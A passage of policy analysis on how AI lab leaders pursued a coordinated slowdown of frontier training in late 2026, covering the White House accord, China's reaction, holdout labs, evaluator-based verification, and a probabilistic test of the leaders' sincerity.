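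The November elections improved the chances of a law, but perhaps not by enough. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Democrats also disagree about who should write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their committees' authority.

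The labs could not overrule the president, but they tried to persuade him. According to Alberto, Altman tempted him with the prospect of a Nobel Peace Prize. But for a year before the essay, OpenAI's president had been funding a political group that opposes rules that would delay AI, so the company's leadership had helped create some of the resistance it met in September.

### The White House accord

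On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit, the Associated Press and Forbes reported its terms that week. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, and Trump said he would name someone to supervise it all. He called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

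The accord was still surprising, because two weeks earlier Trump had said that AI needed no guardrail except himself. It also included Meta and Nvidia, which had not endorsed Amodei's essay on the first day. In November, Amodei compared the accord's measures to his embedded evaluators, writing that it "advocated similar steps across the industry."

But the reported terms cover how a company supervises itself, and a lab could follow all of them while training as fast as it can. A lab that broke them would face only embarrassment, so the accord does little to change what each lab gains by racing. A voluntary promise can still help in an assurance game if it makes rivals more confident in one another. This one probably didn't help much, because companies that wanted to slow down and companies that saw no need to were equally willing to sign it.

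### How China answered

Chinese state media treated Amodei's plan as an attack. Alberto quoted the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, calling it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

The plan did invite this reading, because Amodei wanted both to coordinate with China and to deny it advanced chips. He repeated both aims in November. From Beijing's point of view, China was six to twelve months behind and would be agreeing to stay behind. Ruwitch reported that Beijing sees itself as the underdog in AI, though many people in China share some of the American leaders' concerns. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told him that Chinese companies would follow the lead of their government, whose "worst nightmare" would be an attack on a critical Chinese system by a Chinese model.

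That shared fear may explain why the two governments agreed to cooperate. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported that month. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei applauded the channel, which could help contain an accident like the one at Hugging Face but does not commit either side to training more slowly.

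Lab leaders cannot negotiate with Beijing, but China's position limits how long American labs can slow down together more than whether they can start. Even a three-month pause would probably have fitted within the lead that Amodei thinks they have. He kept chip controls in his plan, which made China's agreement less likely but also less necessary. Since he doubted that China would agree anyway, that was a reasonable choice, but it means he cannot blame only China for the lack of a global deal.

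### The labs that did not join in

Mark Zuckerberg responded on 15 September. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If every lab held back its unsafe models, the labs would not need a common speed. But that requires every lab to recognise when its models are unsafe and be willing to wait, and the summer's incidents suggest that labs often find out afterwards.

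Meta's refusal made an agreement impossible only if the others needed Meta. The leader in the earlier example was 41% sure that all four of his rivals would slow down. If he needed only one of them, he would be 80% sure of that rival, and he would slow down. Alberto thought in September that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up. If he was right, those two could have slowed the frontier without Meta, and Zuckerberg's answer was not a good excuse for them to keep going.

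Google gave rivals a better excuse not to slow down, since it kept releasing Gemini 4 models in October and November. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", as Freedom Bunker reported. Google must have done much of the work on these models before 12 September, so the releases do not prove that it ignored Hassabis's endorsement of the essay, which did not commit Alphabet to anything. But a rival watching the releases would have had little reason to think that Google was slowing down.

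Amodei had already allowed for holdouts in his September essay. He called regulation the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

### Who could check a slowdown?

If Altman and Amodei had agreed on a limit, each would have needed to know that the other was keeping to it. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested in his September essay that labs could limit the computing power that goes into training, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Computing power is the easiest of these to check, because a big run shows up in the cluster's records. The use of AI to improve AI is much harder to check, because deciding what counts takes judgement.

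Amodei called embedded evaluators the "key step for verifiability". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz questions how much the labs let these evaluators see. His doubts matter more for a joint limit than for one company's promise, because a rival will assume that the evaluators can't see the parts that matter.

The evaluators also have to be acceptable to the other side. The American Conservative complains that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. If that is right, it comes to $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. A client that provides so little of a firm's revenue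 can still matter a great deal to the people who handle its account. Arthur Andersen got about $52 million from Enron in 2000, only around 0.6% of its revenue, but the partners who handled Enron depended on it, and the firm's audits failed.

An evaluator that found a lab had broken a private pact would also lack the penalties that, in Karpf's view, give bank supervisors their influence, and could only tell people about the breach.

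The leaders had more power to remove this obstacle than any of the others. Two labs could have hired the same evaluator to tell each of them whether the other had started a training run above the agreed size. The answer need not reveal trade secrets, though lawyers would want to make sure it did not reveal launch dates. Even without a limit to check, an evaluator could have told each lab which safeguards the other used. Yet on 30 November, eleven weeks after Altman publicly agreed with Amodei, Altman and Brockman were still complaining that OpenAI did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Embedding evaluators takes time, and eleven weeks is not long for companies that distrust each other, but the labs could have told each other how they test their models without waiting for Trump or Xi.

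### How the four readings did

The absence of a joint limit tells us little by itself. Antitrust law, a hostile president and a short deadline meant that sincere leaders would probably have failed too. Suppose 95% of groups of sincere leaders would have had no joint limit after eleven weeks, and all groups of insincere ones. If we began at even odds, the chance that they are sincere falls only to

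0.95 / (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49%.

The steps that they could take without permission are better evidence. Suppose half of sincere groups would have shared their safety standards by then, and a tenth of insincere ones. For a group that had not, the chance falls to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 36%.

These figures are guesses, but they show why it is more useful to ask what each leader did with the freedom he had.

If competition prevents a leader from going slower, we would expect him to push for verification once his rivals agreed, and then to slow down. Amodei comes closest to doing this. He let evaluators in, asked for a waiver, proposed a law that would bind his own company and delayed a training run. Google's releases support his claim that competitors would not wait for him. But his delay was short and he delayed alone, so his rivals' agreement does not seem to have made much difference to how far he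 went.

**He could do more alone than he admits.** The labs' own pauses of a few weeks support this reading a little, although OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit. Both labs also face pressure from their staff. Just before Thanksgiving, Madison Mills reported in Axios that many employees at the two companies believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei announced his delay six days after that report, but he had probably decided before it came out, because the delayed run had been due to start in November.

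One explanation is that Amodei says what profits his company. National Review's editors wrote that they "remain suspicious of early movers who call for government regulation", and The American Conservative expects pacing to create a cartel that would benefit Anthropic. Anthropic did go public during these weeks. But if the leaders had wanted only the appearance of regulation, the accord had already given it to them with almost no sacrifice. Two months later, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block his training runs, and Altman and Brockman asked for a cap on how capable their products may become. None of them had anything obvious to gain by reopening the subject, unless they expected a Democratic Congress to write a harsher law without them. That is possible, since the proposals came four weeks after the election.

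One reading is that such a leader names conditions he expects nobody ever to meet. The weeks after 12 September are the best evidence on this, because other leaders had at least said yes. If the reading is right, we would expect the leader to find a new condition. Altman's November call for shared thresholds could be one, since he did not say where the first threshold should be. It could equally be an attempt to fill in what the September statements had left out. Musk fits this reading better, because he endorsed the essay while saying that research was unlikely to slow.

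Hassabis is the hardest to judge. In January he said a pause would be useless unless the whole world agreed, and in November he endorsed a British call for a global pact. He has been consistent, but Trump and the Global Times have made that easy, because the world has not agreed and he has not yet had to show what he would do if it did.
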